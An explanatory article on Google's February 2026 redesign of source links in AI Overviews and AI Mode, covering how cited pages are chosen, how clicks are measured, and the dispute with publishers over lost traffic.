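# Google's February 2026 change to links in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the dispute over publishers' traffic

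## What are AI Overviews and AI Mode, and why do their links matter to publishers?

AI Overviews are short summaries, written by Google's Gemini language models, that appear at or near the top of many search results pages. AI Mode is Google's conversational search, which replaces the usual results page with a longer AI-written response and lets the user ask follow-up questions. Both draw on other people's web pages and link to some of them. On 17 February 2026 Google made the link icons more prominent on desktop and mobile, and on desktop it began showing the links in pop-ups that open when the user moves the pointer over an icon. The redesign was modest, but it came while publishers (anyone who runs a website that depends on readers, especially news organisations) were complaining that AI answers cut visits to their sites.

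### The exchange behind ordinary search

Google uses programs called crawlers to follow links around the web and copy the pages they find. It stores the copies in an index, which it searches when someone types a query. It then ranks the matching pages and shows each one as a link with a title and a short extract, or snippet. These unpaid links are the ordinary results, also called organic results to distinguish them from the advertisements around them.

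No contract governs the exchange between Google and publishers. A site owner can tell Google's crawler not to visit, but few do because the site would lose its visitors from Google. Google gets the material that makes its search engine worth using and sells advertisements beside it. Its revenue from search and related advertising grew 17% in a year, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The publisher gets free referral traffic, meaning visits that reach a site from another service.

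Most digital publishers make money mainly from advertising, and an advertisement on a publisher's page earns money only if somebody loads the page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited in their US sample. Other sites sell things or hope that a reader who arrives for one free article will eventually subscribe. Google suggests in its current guide for website owners that people who arrive from AI answers may be more inclined to subscribe or buy. Someone who reads the information on Google's page and doesn't visit the publisher's site sees none of the publisher's advertisements and no invitation to subscribe.

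A snippet rarely did that much damage, because its two lines of text mostly advertised the page behind them. Xu and colleagues describe the old arrangement as one in which Google decided which pages to list and readers judged for themselves which to open and believe. An AI summary of several pages can tell readers enough that they don't need to open any of them.

### From a query to an answer with links

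When someone asks Google how to fix a lawn full of weeds, which is Google's own example, its systems first determine whether to produce an AI Overview. They produce one only when they determine that a summary would add something to the ordinary results, and Overviews "often don't trigger", according to *AI features and your website*, an earlier Google guide for site owners.

Google described the later steps in a November 2026 document, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, and Schwartz (2026) reproduced them in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. The system takes the ranked results for the query, checks that they are relevant, and passes snippets from those pages to the language model as the basis for the summary.

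The model may also run further searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For the weedy lawn, the extra queries might cover the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. They run at the same time, against the same search index, and each returns pages on one part of the problem. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search division, said on a podcast covered by Search Engine Journal that the system splits a complex query into parts, retrieves results for each, and combines them into one answer.

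The model then writes a response using the pages it has just retrieved and what it learned in training. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and Google also calls it grounding. Grounding should make the response more current and less likely to contain made-up information, though it guarantees neither. Google warns in a help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

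The links come from a step Google calls corroboration, in which the model cites pages that support what it has written. Google's systems then select which of these pages to display and whether to show them as inline links (small icons beside the statements they support), grouped cards, or a carousel that the user can expand. The systems balance relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. A page can therefore contribute to an answer without getting a visible link.

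A page needs no special preparation to be linked in AI Overviews and AI Mode, as long as Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet, and the site's owner has not opted out of AI answers. Owners have been able to opt out only since 2026, so for the first two years of AI Overviews, a page eligible for the ordinary results was generally eligible for the AI Overview too.

### Two products and their users

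AI Overviews began as the Search Generative Experience, an opt-in experiment that Google announced in May 2023. Google renamed it and released it to users in the United States in May 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). Within days, it produced a summary suggesting glue to keep cheese on pizza, advice that came from an old forum post. Google blamed misread queries and gaps in the available material, but kept the feature and expanded it to other countries. It now sells advertisements around AI Overviews in more than 200 markets.

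Google announced AI Mode later, on 5 March 2025, according to Seobility's *Google AI Mode*. The search consultant Aleyda Solis reported that a general US release followed, using a custom version of the Gemini 2.5 model. Google expanded AI Mode globally that October.

For users, the main difference is that Overviews appear automatically. Users can't turn them off, but after searching they can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links. AI Mode suits questions that might once have taken several searches. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reports Pichai's figure that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones. Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different links in each.

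Readers can still scroll past an AI Overview to the ordinary search results. AI Mode replaces those results with its response, so a publisher whose site isn't linked in the response has little chance of getting a visit from that search.

Pichai said in July 2026 that Google had recently combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, ties AI Mode's growth to AI Overviews, the older of the two.

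Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. PPC Land (2026) reports from the same event that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Monthly user totals measure reach, so someone who sees one Overview in a month may count as much as someone who sees fifty.

In October 2026, AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of the searches in data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, Goodwin reports. AI Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the 55,393 trending queries that Xu and colleagues ran through Google from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Queries phrased as questions produced an Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all other queries. These rates imply that only about 8% of the sample were questions, so a site that depends on "how do I" searches, like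 the gardening site with advice on weeds, will encounter AI Overviews far more often than the 13.7% average suggests.

### Counting clicks

The dispute over traffic involves a few measures. An impression is counted each time a link is shown to a user, and a click is counted each time a user follows it. The click-through rate, or CTR, is clicks divided by impressions. A zero-click search is one that ends without the user clicking through to any website. These searches existed before AI answers, since Google has long shown information such as the weather or a football score directly on the results page.

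An example with invented numbers shows how the measures fit together. Suppose 1,000 people see a results page about weedy lawns with an AI Overview at the top, and nobody clicks more than once or clicks an advertisement.

| What people do (invented figures) | People |
|---|---|
| Click an ordinary result | 300 |
| Click a link in the AI Overview | 20 |
| Leave without clicking | 680 |

The zero-click share is 68%. Suppose one gardening site appears both among the ordinary results and in the Overview. Of the 300 people who click an ordinary result, 90 choose this site, and of the 20 who click in the Overview, 8 do, so the site receives 98 visits. If all 1,000 people saw both links, the click-through rate (CTR) is 9% for the ordinary result and 0.8% for the Overview link.

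Suppose also that the same page without an Overview would have sent the site 140 visits. Google could then correctly report that its AI answer had sent the site 8 visits, and the site's owner could correctly complain that the answer had reduced the site's total by 42. If a better design doubled the clicks on the site's link in the Overview to 16 and changed nothing else, the site would still get 34 fewer visits than it would without the Overview.

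CTR also depends on what counts as a showing. If only 100 of the 1,000 people open the panel containing the link, the same 8 clicks give a CTR of 0.8% when counting everyone who saw the page, or 8% when counting only those who saw the link.

Site owners get their actual figures from Search Console, Google's free tool that shows how their pages appear and perform in Search. For most of the time AI Overviews had existed, Google included clicks from AI answers in the general total for web search, so site owners couldn't see them separately. Google introduced separate reports in 2026, which at first covered impressions, broken down by page, country and device (The Decoder, *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*). By the end of August, it was extending them to site owners worldwide (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*). It added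 clicks and CTR only on 1 December (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). By then, publishers had been arguing about lost clicks for more than two years.

Even the new reports don't show how many visits websites would have received without AI answers. As Wilson-Beales (2026) points out in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, they cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced. Pichai said in July 2026 that AI features in Search were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. If that meant two billion clicks, spread over 2.5 billion monthly users, it would be less than one click per person per week. Google's total also doesn't show how many clicks the ordinary results would have drawn from the same searches.

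### What a link is for

A link in an AI answer lets readers check a claim against its source and sends visitors to that source. On its help page, Google tells users to double-check important information by clicking the supporting links. Xu and colleagues treat the links as a structural part of an Overview because the design is supposed to let readers trace every claim to a particular page. For example, a reader who sees that the tip to put glue on pizza came from an old forum post has most of what they need to judge it.

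Publishers mostly care about whether people visit their sites. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, argues that Google takes large amounts of web content for its answers and sends little traffic back, and that the answers are now accurate enough to break people's habit of clicking through. If that is right, better answers make the publishers' position worse, because readers who trust a summary have less reason to check it. Google replies that AI features lead people to search more, that the answers link to a wider range of sites, and that people who click from a page with an Overview are more likely to spend longer on the site they reach. More searches could in principle make up for fewer clicks per search, but this would have to be measured, and longer visits help only the sites that people open.

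On the old results page the two purposes mostly went together, because readers usually had to open a page to find out what it contained. In an AI answer, a link can serve one without the other. For example, a panel might show a site's name, a headline and perhaps a line of description when the pointer rests on an icon. A doubtful reader who recognises the site as a newspaper's or a hospital's can return to the summary reassured. The link has helped that reader judge the claim, if only by the source's reputation, but the site has received no visit. A row of attractive cards under the answer might draw many visits while leaving it unclear which card supports which sentence.

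## What did Google change in February 2026?

Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, announced the redesign in a post on X on 17 February 2026. On desktop, groups of links in AI Overviews and AI Mode would open in a pop-up when the user moved the pointer over them, "so you can jump right into a website to learn more". Google would also show "more descriptive and prominent link icons within the response" on both desktop and mobile. Stein said the new design was "more engaging" in Google's tests but gave no figures.

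Schoon's *Google is making source links a bit more clickable in AI Overviews* reproduced Stein's description of both changes but summarised them as if the new icons were part of the pop-up. Stein described them separately, which matters because phone users got only the icons.

Stein attached a screenshot of the pop-up. Southern, in *Google Says Links Will Be More Visible In AI Overviews*, says it showed each source's site name, favicon (the small logo on a browser tab) and a short description. Roth (2026), in The Verge's *Google’s AI search results will make links more obvious*, also mentions images beside the descriptions. The marketing agency Exposure Ninja tried the feature that week and described it on 20 February in *Will Google’s New AI Hover Links Actually Increase CTR?* (2026). It found that each card had a thumbnail, usually square, the article's headline and the start of what looked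 like the page's meta description, a summary that the site owner writes in the page's code for search engines.

A card therefore contains roughly the same information as an ordinary result, plus a picture. But readers see the card only if they move the pointer to the right spot, whereas they can see an ordinary result just by scrolling to it.

### Reaching a website before and after

Before the change, desktop users could find an answer's sources through small citation icons in the text or in a panel to the right of the answer. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Link Update, Click Share Data & ChatGPT Fan-Outs* describes the icons as easy to miss. According to Exposure Ninja, the panel in AI Overviews was a stack of three sources with little indication of what each page offered. The agency's impression, for which it gives no figures, is that most users scrolled past the panel unless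 they recognised a logo or a product.

In AI Mode, clicking an icon highlighted the matching sources in the panel on the right instead of opening a website. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Hover Style Inline Links* (2025) includes a screenshot of this, which was the normal behaviour at the time.

Before the change, a reader who wanted to check the source of advice in an AI Mode response, such as when to spray a weedy lawn, had to click the icon, find the highlighted source on the right and click again. In the new design, the reader moves the pointer to the icon, a group of cards opens over the answer, and clicking a card leads to the site.

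| Route to a website | What the reader does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Old AI Mode on desktop, starting from a sentence | Click the icon, then click the highlighted source at the side | Two clicks |
| Old design on desktop, starting from the side panel | Click a source | One click |
| New design on desktop, starting from a sentence | Rest the pointer on the icon, then click a card | One pointer movement and one click |
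| Phone, as of mid-2026, starting from a sentence | Tap the icon, then tap a link in the list | Two taps |

So the pop-up saves a click only for people who want the source of a particular statement. Someone who just wants a good page about lawns could already click a source at the side.

The cards' new position may matter more than the click they save. Charlie Marchant, Exposure Ninja's chief executive, tried the cards on dozens of searches and stressed that they appear in the middle of the screen, where the user is already looking. They also appear next to the statement they support, so the user no longer has to work out which source in the panel belongs to which sentence.

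Accounts differ on what users must hover over to bring up the link cards. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) describes a test version in which they hover over a link icon. Two agencies, Exposure Ninja and SEO Sherpa, the latter in *Google’s Contextual Overlay Link Cards Are Now Live in AI Mode*, say it is a word or phrase. Google may have used more than one kind of trigger.

Whatever triggers the pop-up, it opens without a click, so it will sometimes open for people who are only moving their pointer across the page. This makes the design harder to judge by its click-through rate. If the pop-up in the invented gardening example opened for 200 people instead of 100, and the same 8 clicked, the rate would fall from 8% to 4%, even though the site got the same number of visitors.

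Grouping also has a drawback for individual sites. SEO Sherpa points out that a site cited in a pop-up competes with the other sources for the same statement. A reader who opens the group may well click only one of them.

Some text links in AI Mode, such as brand names mentioned in a response, had always led straight to a website. On 24 March 2026, five weeks after Stein's announcement, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Changing Some Links To Overlay Cards* (2026) reported a test in which these links opened a pop-up instead. Brodie Clark, who tracks changes to Google's results pages and had spotted the test, noted that users now had to click again to reach the site. The same pop-up had removed a click for users who reached sites through an icon. In May, Google announced hover previews for single inline links on desktop in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in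 Search*.

### What phone users got

Stein promised the pop-up only for desktop, where users can rest a pointer on an icon. Exposure Ninja confirmed that it didn't appear on mobile. Mobile users got only the new icons from the February redesign.

Stein didn't explain what made the icons more descriptive. One design Google tested in AI Mode the previous autumn put favicons on the links, which would at least let readers recognise a familiar site before tapping. When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed rules on how Google credits its sources, Google replied in words close to Stein's, calling attribution in AI Overviews "market-leading, with descriptive and prominent link icons within the response". Google gave this as a reason why formal rules on attribution were unnecessary, though more noticeable icons don't by themselves show that an answer credits the right pages.

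Phone users still had to tap twice to reach a website from one of these icons. In mid-2026 the first tap opened a vertical list of links, according to Gagan Ghotra, another search specialist who posts sightings of Google's tests. Ghotra had noticed Google testing a replacement that also requires a second tap. Search Engine Roundtable describes it as a row of cards at the bottom of the screen that the user swipes left or right.

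Most Google searches happen on phones, where the more substantial half of the redesign was unavailable. Exposure Ninja puts the split at roughly 65% mobile and 35% desktop, without naming a source. According to PPC Land, the search researcher Rand Fishkin said desktop-only data from the firm Datos was missing "the two-thirds of searches that happen on mobile".

Desktop accounts for a larger share of visits from Google Search than of searches. In 2025 the search-marketing company BrightEdge found that 44% of Google Search referrals came from desktop and 53% from mobile, according to Search Engine Land. If 35% of searches are on desktop and 65% on mobile, a desktop search would lead to a website visit about one and a half times as often as a mobile search. This ratio is rough because the figures come from different data, but it fits Exposure Ninja's argument that people at work computers do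 longer and more careful research.

In BrightEdge's 2025 data, reported by Search Engine Journal, AI Overviews appeared for 39% more search terms on desktop than on mobile and filled 80% more of the screen (1,110 pixels against 617). If desktop accounts for 35% of searches and each desktop search is 39% more likely than a mobile one to produce an Overview, about 43% of Overviews appear on desktop. This is only an estimate, because BrightEdge counted search terms and some terms are far more popular than others. None of these figures covers AI Mode.

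The pop-up could therefore reach between a third and just under half of the people who saw an AI Overview, and only if they moved their pointer over a citation. On any of these splits, three or four of the invented gardening site's 8 visits from the Overview would have come from desktop users, so even if the pop-up doubled desktop clicks, the site would gain only three or four visits.

### The tests before the launch

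Google often tests new designs on some users without announcing them, and search specialists who notice them post screenshots. The hover pop-up first became public this way, nearly twelve weeks before Stein's post.

On 27 November 2025 SERP Alert, the account where Clark publishes such sightings, posted a video of a new kind of citation in AI Mode. The post, whose text is preserved in Briefly's *Google AI Mode Testing Hover Style Inline Links* (2025), compared the citations to ones that had recently appeared in AI Overviews and said that clicking them opened a separate, scrollable feed of links. Search Engine Roundtable, a news site for search specialists, covered the video on 1 December and described the feature that Google kept at launch, which showed the sources on top of the answer when the pointer moved over a link card. The site guessed that the test might be one of the new ways to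 encourage clicks that Google had said it was trying. Stein had been talking about links since August, when, as Southern recalls, he called showing more inline links the company's "north star".

The next sightings were in AI Overviews. On 3 February 2026 an X user, Harpreet Chatha, posted a picture of an unfamiliar citation style there and asked whether anyone had seen it. Ghotra and a third observer, Sachin Patel, saw it too within a couple of days. A writer for Search Engine Roundtable triggered it in Safari on a desktop in New York on 6 February. The site's article of 9 February called the new elements "contextual overlay link cards". Hovering over a link icon opened an overlay with cards for the pages cited for that line of text. According to the article, the design was not yet fully live, but Google seemed to be testing it heavily.

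Stein's announcement came eight days after that article. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) treated it as the official launch of the cards from the February test, under the plainer name of hover pop-ups. The reported sightings can't show how many people were in either test or what else Google tried and dropped, because they come only from people who happened to see a trial design and posted it.

### How far and how fast it spread

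According to Search Engine Roundtable, the rollout began on the day of the announcement. Stein did not say which countries were included or when every user would have the new design. By 20 February, Exposure Ninja was finding the cards across its desktop searches in the UK, so at least some users outside the United States had them within three days. SEO Sherpa reported in an undated article that the pop-up had become fully visible in AI Mode on desktop. Both are marketing agencies describing what they saw on their own screens, which is weak evidence about a product with billions of users.

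Google's announcements about links have not always matched what people could see. In December 2025, Google said it was adding more inline links to AI Mode, changing their design, and adding short introductions explaining why a link might be worth opening. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* later added a live example and commented that the feature was "maybe rolling out in February 2026", about two months after the announcement.

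The February pop-up had the opposite problem, because some people had it early. The search consultant Lily Ray wrote on launch day that she had already been seeing the new links. Some desktop users therefore had the pop-up before 17 February, while others may not have received it until later. If a publisher compares clicks before and after that date, any effect on traffic would appear as a gradual change, which is harder to separate from the other changes in search that winter.

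## How did publishers and search specialists react?

Search specialists mostly liked the new links, though several doubted that they would send websites many more visitors. Publishers' organisations commented extensively on AI answers that month but said little about the redesign. Nobody outside Google had click figures, only Stein's statement that the new design was "more engaging" in tests.

### Search specialists

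Barry Schwartz wrote on Search Engine Roundtable the day after the announcement that the pop-ups should make people more likely to click through to websites, at least compared with the older design. He called them an improvement but added, "I'd love to see the data". The search consultant Lily Ray was "REALLY hoping it sticks!" Google tries many designs and drops some of them.

Schoon also welcomed the change, on the grounds that critics had long accused Google of "burying" links to the web. Matt Southern argued in a weekly round-up for Search Engine Journal that it might work because a preview card, unlike the old citations, gives people enough information to decide whether to click. Some will decide not to, though, because they can now use the card to rule out a page they would once have had to open to find out what it was.

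Others were less enthusiastic because Google had made similar announcements before. It had added link carousels to AI Mode in August 2025 and promised more inline links in December. Aleyda Solis introduced the February change in SEOFOMO's *This Week's SEO & AI Search News* (2026), a newsletter for search specialists, with the words "Let's see if this time it actually makes a difference". In his news report on the launch, Southern drew attention to the phrase "more engaging" and wrote that the industry would have to measure any effect on clicks over time.

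The phone news site PhoneArena was the least impressed. In *Google is changing AI overviews in search results*, its writer saw no point in a pop-up when the sources were already listed at the side, except perhaps for someone who had scrolled far down a long answer, and guessed that most websites would get no extra traffic. The site also asked its readers whether the changes would help websites. Of the 64 who voted, 59 chose "No, and Google is very aware of that fact", 3 thought the change too small to help, and 2 expected more traffic. A poll of 64 volunteers is weak evidence of public opinion, and the most popular answer combined a forecast about traffic with an accusation against Google.

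### Publishers and their trade bodies

On 28 January 2026 the CMA opened a consultation on new rules for Google Search, including one on how AI answers should credit their sources. This gave publishers an obvious place to comment on the redesign the following month, and trade bodies sent long responses. The News Media Association, which represents UK newspapers, didn't mention the redesign. Neither did News Media Europe (2026), which concentrated on audits and on controls over how Google uses articles. The US-based News/Media Alliance set out in detail how Google should link to its sources but didn't discuss the new pop-ups.

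The American and European groups' silence is weak evidence of what they thought. They filed their responses on 25 February, eight days after the launch, and had probably written most of them before the launch. They were also arguing for binding rules, so a design that Google could withdraw the following month was of little use to them.

The February pop-up partly meets the trade bodies' demands. The News/Media Alliance wanted a visible link on any sentence or clause that materially relies on a publisher's work, instead of "a list of sources provided in bulk". The News Media Association asked for much the same and wanted the CMA to require "prominent" attribution, because it considered the proposed word, "sufficient", too weak. Under these proposals, advice on when to spray a weedy lawn would carry a visible link to the gardening site that supplied it. The pop-up does attach sources to a particular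 statement, but it groups them together and hides their names until the reader moves the pointer.

One publisher had asked for something similar before the launch, at a meeting on 11 February with 43 businesses and 10 trade associations. It wanted ordinary blue links directly within the AI Overview, according to the summary in the CMA's *Search SMS* (2026). Two other publishers raised problems that better links would do little to solve. One had found large sections of an article reproduced in an Overview, which gives readers less reason to open the original, however clearly Google links to it. The other had found its brand next to an incorrect summary of its own product review. A more prominent link would make that mistake easier to check, but it would also associate the publisher more closely with it.

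The general complaint continued after the redesign. In April, Jessie Willms, who co-founded a newsletter about search for journalists, told the Columbia Journalism Review for *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) that Google was taking publishers' content and "basically not attributing it to you or giving you any meaningful clicks". The article was prompted mainly by Google's experiments with rewriting headlines, and Willms was describing Google's whole relationship with newsrooms, not judging the pop-ups specifically. Still, her remark suggests that the mood had not changed much after two months of the pop-ups.

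### What Google told publishers

Google said it had listened to publishers. On 11 February, the day of the CMA's meeting, Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, spoke to editors and product managers at a conference in London. *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reports the speech, which is better known for her description of an opt-out from AI Overviews as a "huge engineering project". She also recalled that publishers had been worried about attribution and whether they would still be seen. "Our product teams have responded by putting more links on AIO [AI Overviews]," she said.

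Connal spoke six days before Stein's announcement and used the past tense, so the remark probably refers to links that Google had added earlier. It still shows how Google understood the complaint. More links help people see publishers, but publishers that depend on advertising and subscriptions also need visits, and Connal gave no figures for those.

Two weeks later, Google made a fuller case in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), arguing that it already had every reason to credit its sources well. It said that if it credited publishers poorly, they would get less traffic, more of them would withdraw their pages from AI answers, and the answers would get worse. This is plausible, but it depends on publishers being able to withdraw without losing their place in ordinary results, which they couldn't yet do in February 2026. It also depends on the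 answers being worse without those publishers, and a participant at the CMA meeting suggested that Google could replace a publisher that left with a competing publisher.

Google also argued that too many links could reduce clicks. If someone asks for the population of London, its systems may retrieve pages about London in Canada as well as London in the UK, and then discard the Canadian ones. Google said that a rule requiring links to everything that contributed to an answer could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, which would annoy users and make them trust the links less. But the trade bodies were asking for links to pages that an answer "materially relies on", which would exclude the discarded Canadian pages. It is harder to settle who decides which pages an answer relies on when it blends several, and Google is right that nobody had offered a workable definition.

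The claim that extra links can cost clicks is one that Google could test. It presented the claim as reasoning, without results.

### What "more engaging" could mean

Stein's full claim was that the new design was "more engaging, making it easier to get to great content across the web". "More engaging" could refer to any of several things Google can record. "Making it easier" describes what the design allows people to do, which does not establish that more of them visited other sites.

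| What Google could have counted | How it could rise without more visits to websites |
|---|---|
| Hovers over link icons | Larger icons lie in the path of more passing pointers |
| Pop-ups opened | They now open without a click |
| Time spent on the answer | People stay on Google to read the cards |
| Follow-up questions | People ask Google again instead of opening a page |
| Clicks on links in the answer | Some of these people would otherwise have clicked an ordinary result |

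Even the last of these is not quite a count of visits, because some links in AI Overviews don't lead to an outside website, as Southern (2026) explained that September in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web*.

In the invented search about weedy lawns, clicks on the Overview's links could rise while total visits to websites fell. Of the 1,000 people who saw the page, 20 clicked a link in the Overview and 300 clicked an ordinary result, making 320 visits. Suppose the new design doubles the number of people who open a group of sources, from 100 to 200, and raises clicks in the Overview from 20 to 30. Suppose also that 15 people who would have scrolled down and clicked an ordinary result no longer do so, because 10 click a card instead and 5 are satisfied once they recognise the names in the pop-up. Google could truthfully report that clicks on the Overview's links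 had risen by half, even though total visits had fallen from 320 to 315. If nobody had abandoned the ordinary results, the engagement figures would have been the same, but total visits would have risen to 330.

Google made a similar point to the CMA when it opposed separate traffic reports for each search feature. It argued that the features on a results page compete with one another, so figures for one feature could mislead publishers about their overall traffic. That concern is reasonable, and it applies equally to a test result about the links in AI answers.

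Google has made more specific claims about other link designs. When it put link carousels inside AI Mode responses in August 2025, Stein said that people were "more likely to click" links embedded in the text, according to PPC Land's *Google enhances AI Mode with embedded links to boost web exploration*. In May 2026 Google said that early testers were "significantly more likely to click" links labelled as coming from their news subscriptions. The February announcement didn't mention a rise in clicks. Perhaps there was none worth reporting, or Stein chose a looser word for a short post on X. Even the more specific claims don't show that total clicks rose, because people can prefer one kind of link to another without clicking more links overall.

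### A test that would have settled it

Google could have answered the question with a randomised comparison, which assigns users to each design at random. The two groups then differ only in the design they see, so news events, seasons and other changes to Search affect both equally. A simple before-and-after comparison doesn't separate those effects from the effect of the design.

On desktop, the test would have needed four groups because Google introduced new icons and a pop-up at the same time. One group would have kept the old design, one would have seen only the new icons, one only the pop-up, and one both. On phones, the test would have needed only two groups, one with the old icons and one with the new. Everyone would have stayed in the same group for several weeks, since people may try a new pop-up for a few days and then ignore it.

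The main result would be visits to outside websites per user, counting clicks on ordinary results as well as clicks in the AI answer. Google maintains that AI features lead people to search more, and counting per user rather than per search would include visits from any extra searches the new design prompted. Google would also need to report how many people were in each group, the margin of error, and separate results for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers would want to know how the visits were spread among sites and how many people came straight back to the results page. The News/Media Alliance asked the CMA for that last figure, which it calls "short click versus long click".

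Few organisations could run such a test, because the effect may be small. Southern cited a Pew Research Center finding that users clicked a link in the AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Researchers often plan a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. By that standard, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 160,000 searches in each group. If 32% of searches led to a website, as in the invented example, detecting the same extra click per thousand searches in total clicks to websites would take about 3.4 million searches in each group, because random variation in the larger number can easily hide it. A real test would need somewhat more, since one person's searches tend to resemble each other.

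A Google spokesperson told CJR that the company runs tens of thousands of live traffic experiments every year. The News/Media Alliance, citing the CMA's consultation document, says that Google already has internal experiments showing that its AI features reduce traffic, contrary to its public statements. Tobitt reports that Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, told an event in London on 12 February, also citing internal data, that total referrals from Search had not fallen.

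Outsiders still had no numbers when Google announced more link changes in May. Southern wrote that Google was adding more ways to click without providing the data publishers needed to judge them. By October, Schwartz was no longer as optimistic as in February. In *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, Schwartz (2026) reported another redesign, writing that Google had changed its links "for the umpteenth time" and that its efforts to drive clicks seemed to "continue to fail".

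## Which pages do Google's AI answers link to, and where do the links lead?

A more visible link helps a publisher only if it opens one of the publisher's pages. Most AI answers link to only a few pages, often including some that the user wouldn't find in the ordinary results below. Some links in AI answers open another Google page instead of an outside website.

### How Google chooses the pages

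Google described the process in its document on attribution and factuality, released on 24 November 2026. *Google releases new search ranking transparency hub* (Schwartz, 2026) covered the release, which also explained Google's ranking systems and how site owners can send feedback.

According to Google's guide for site owners, an indexed page that can appear with a snippet doesn't need special files for AI systems, text broken into small pieces or a particular style of writing. The guide recommends first-hand material that other sites can't easily copy, such as an account of why one couple skipped the inspection when buying a house, with a look inside the sewer line, rather than a page like "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers". The advice is meant to improve a site's chances, but no page is guaranteed a link.

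The model adds citations after it has written the response, so a link means that the linked page supports a statement, but doesn't establish that the statement came from there. For example, if an answer about weedy lawns advises pulling up dandelions after rain, the model may have taken this from one gardening site, found it on three, or learned it in training.

A linked page is not always one that the model used to write the sentence that links to it. It often will be, because the retrieved pages are part of the model's input, but Google hasn't published how often. *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026) describes a fuller record that a grounded answer can include: the passages that informed it, the searches that found them, and the part of the answer each source supports. Google Search users see only the links, so they can't check where a sentence came from.

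This matters most to publishers that do original reporting. If a newspaper breaks a story and ten other sites rewrite it, all eleven pages support the same sentence in an AI answer. Google's systems choose among them and may not link to the newspaper. Google's document tells site owners what to do if an answer misattributes their work.

Google also states that its AI features are "integrated directly with Google's core Search ranking and quality systems". In November 2026, Google announced a new Gemini model for Search a couple of days after it had started rolling out a core update, which is a broad change to its ranking systems. Schwartz argued that if the AI features and ranking systems are so closely integrated, their updates probably shouldn't overlap. A site that gained or lost links that month would have trouble working out which change was responsible.

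### Which sites get the links

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested much of this from outside Google. They took their 55,393 queries from Google Trends, which lists popular or rising searches. Every day for 40 days, their program collected trending US queries in 19 categories and searched Google for them from a server in Virginia. It opened a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches couldn't influence the results. When an Overview appeared, the program saved its text and links along with the other links on the page, and the researchers downloaded the pages the Overview cited.

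Overall, 13.7% of the queries produced an Overview. That figure is affected by the sample, which was made up of trending queries, just over half of them about sport, and isn't typical of everything people search for. The rate was 9.8% for sport, 7.5% for politics, 26.6% for health and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. It also rose with the length of the query, from 3.4% for two words to 58.1% for six or more. Queries beginning with "how" produced an Overview 84.3% of the time, and those beginning with "who" 47.9% of the time.

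The 7,583 Overviews contained 61,212 links to sources. The median Overview had eight links, and the number ranged from one to 32. On average, 29.8% of the sites linked in an Overview didn't appear on the first page of results for the same query, and 48% appeared among the first ten links.

Xu and colleagues conclude that Overviews select their sources separately from Google's ranking algorithm. Google's own account suggests the simpler explanation that the model runs extra searches. If a user searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", the model might also search for "how to prevent weeds in lawn". It could then cite a page that ranks first for the second search but nowhere for the first, even though the ranking algorithm works as usual. The researchers compared each Overview only with the results for the original query, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

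Under either explanation, an Overview can leave out a publisher's site that ranks well for the query and link to one that would not have reached the first page of results.

The researchers also compared the credibility of the two sets of links, using a published index that combines several ratings of news sites into a score from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Links in Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for the other links on the page. Aral, Li and Zuo, using broader categories, had earlier found that Overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search did.

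The advantage depends on how far down the page the comparison goes:

| Links compared with the Overview | Average score in the Overview | Average score of the compared links |
|---|---|---|
| First link only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The Overview's average varies slightly between rows because not every query had scored links for each comparison. Someone who opened only the first result would have reached a slightly more credible site than the average Overview source. The Overview scores better than the page as a whole because the page has about 32 links on average, and half go to platforms where anyone can post, such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. Only 14.2% of Overview links went to these platforms. The index had no score for about 40% of the Overview links and half of the others. Another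 rating method, based on how news sites link to one another, showed no clear difference.

The links in Overviews were spread across many sites. The five most-cited sites received 20% of them, whereas the top five sites among the other links received 47%. This gives some support to Google's statement that AI answers link to a wider range of sites, although some of the difference comes from the large number of social media links on the ordinary page. A small publisher still rarely received a link. More than half of the roughly 7,500 sites cited in Overviews appeared just once in 40 days, and together they received about 7% of the links.

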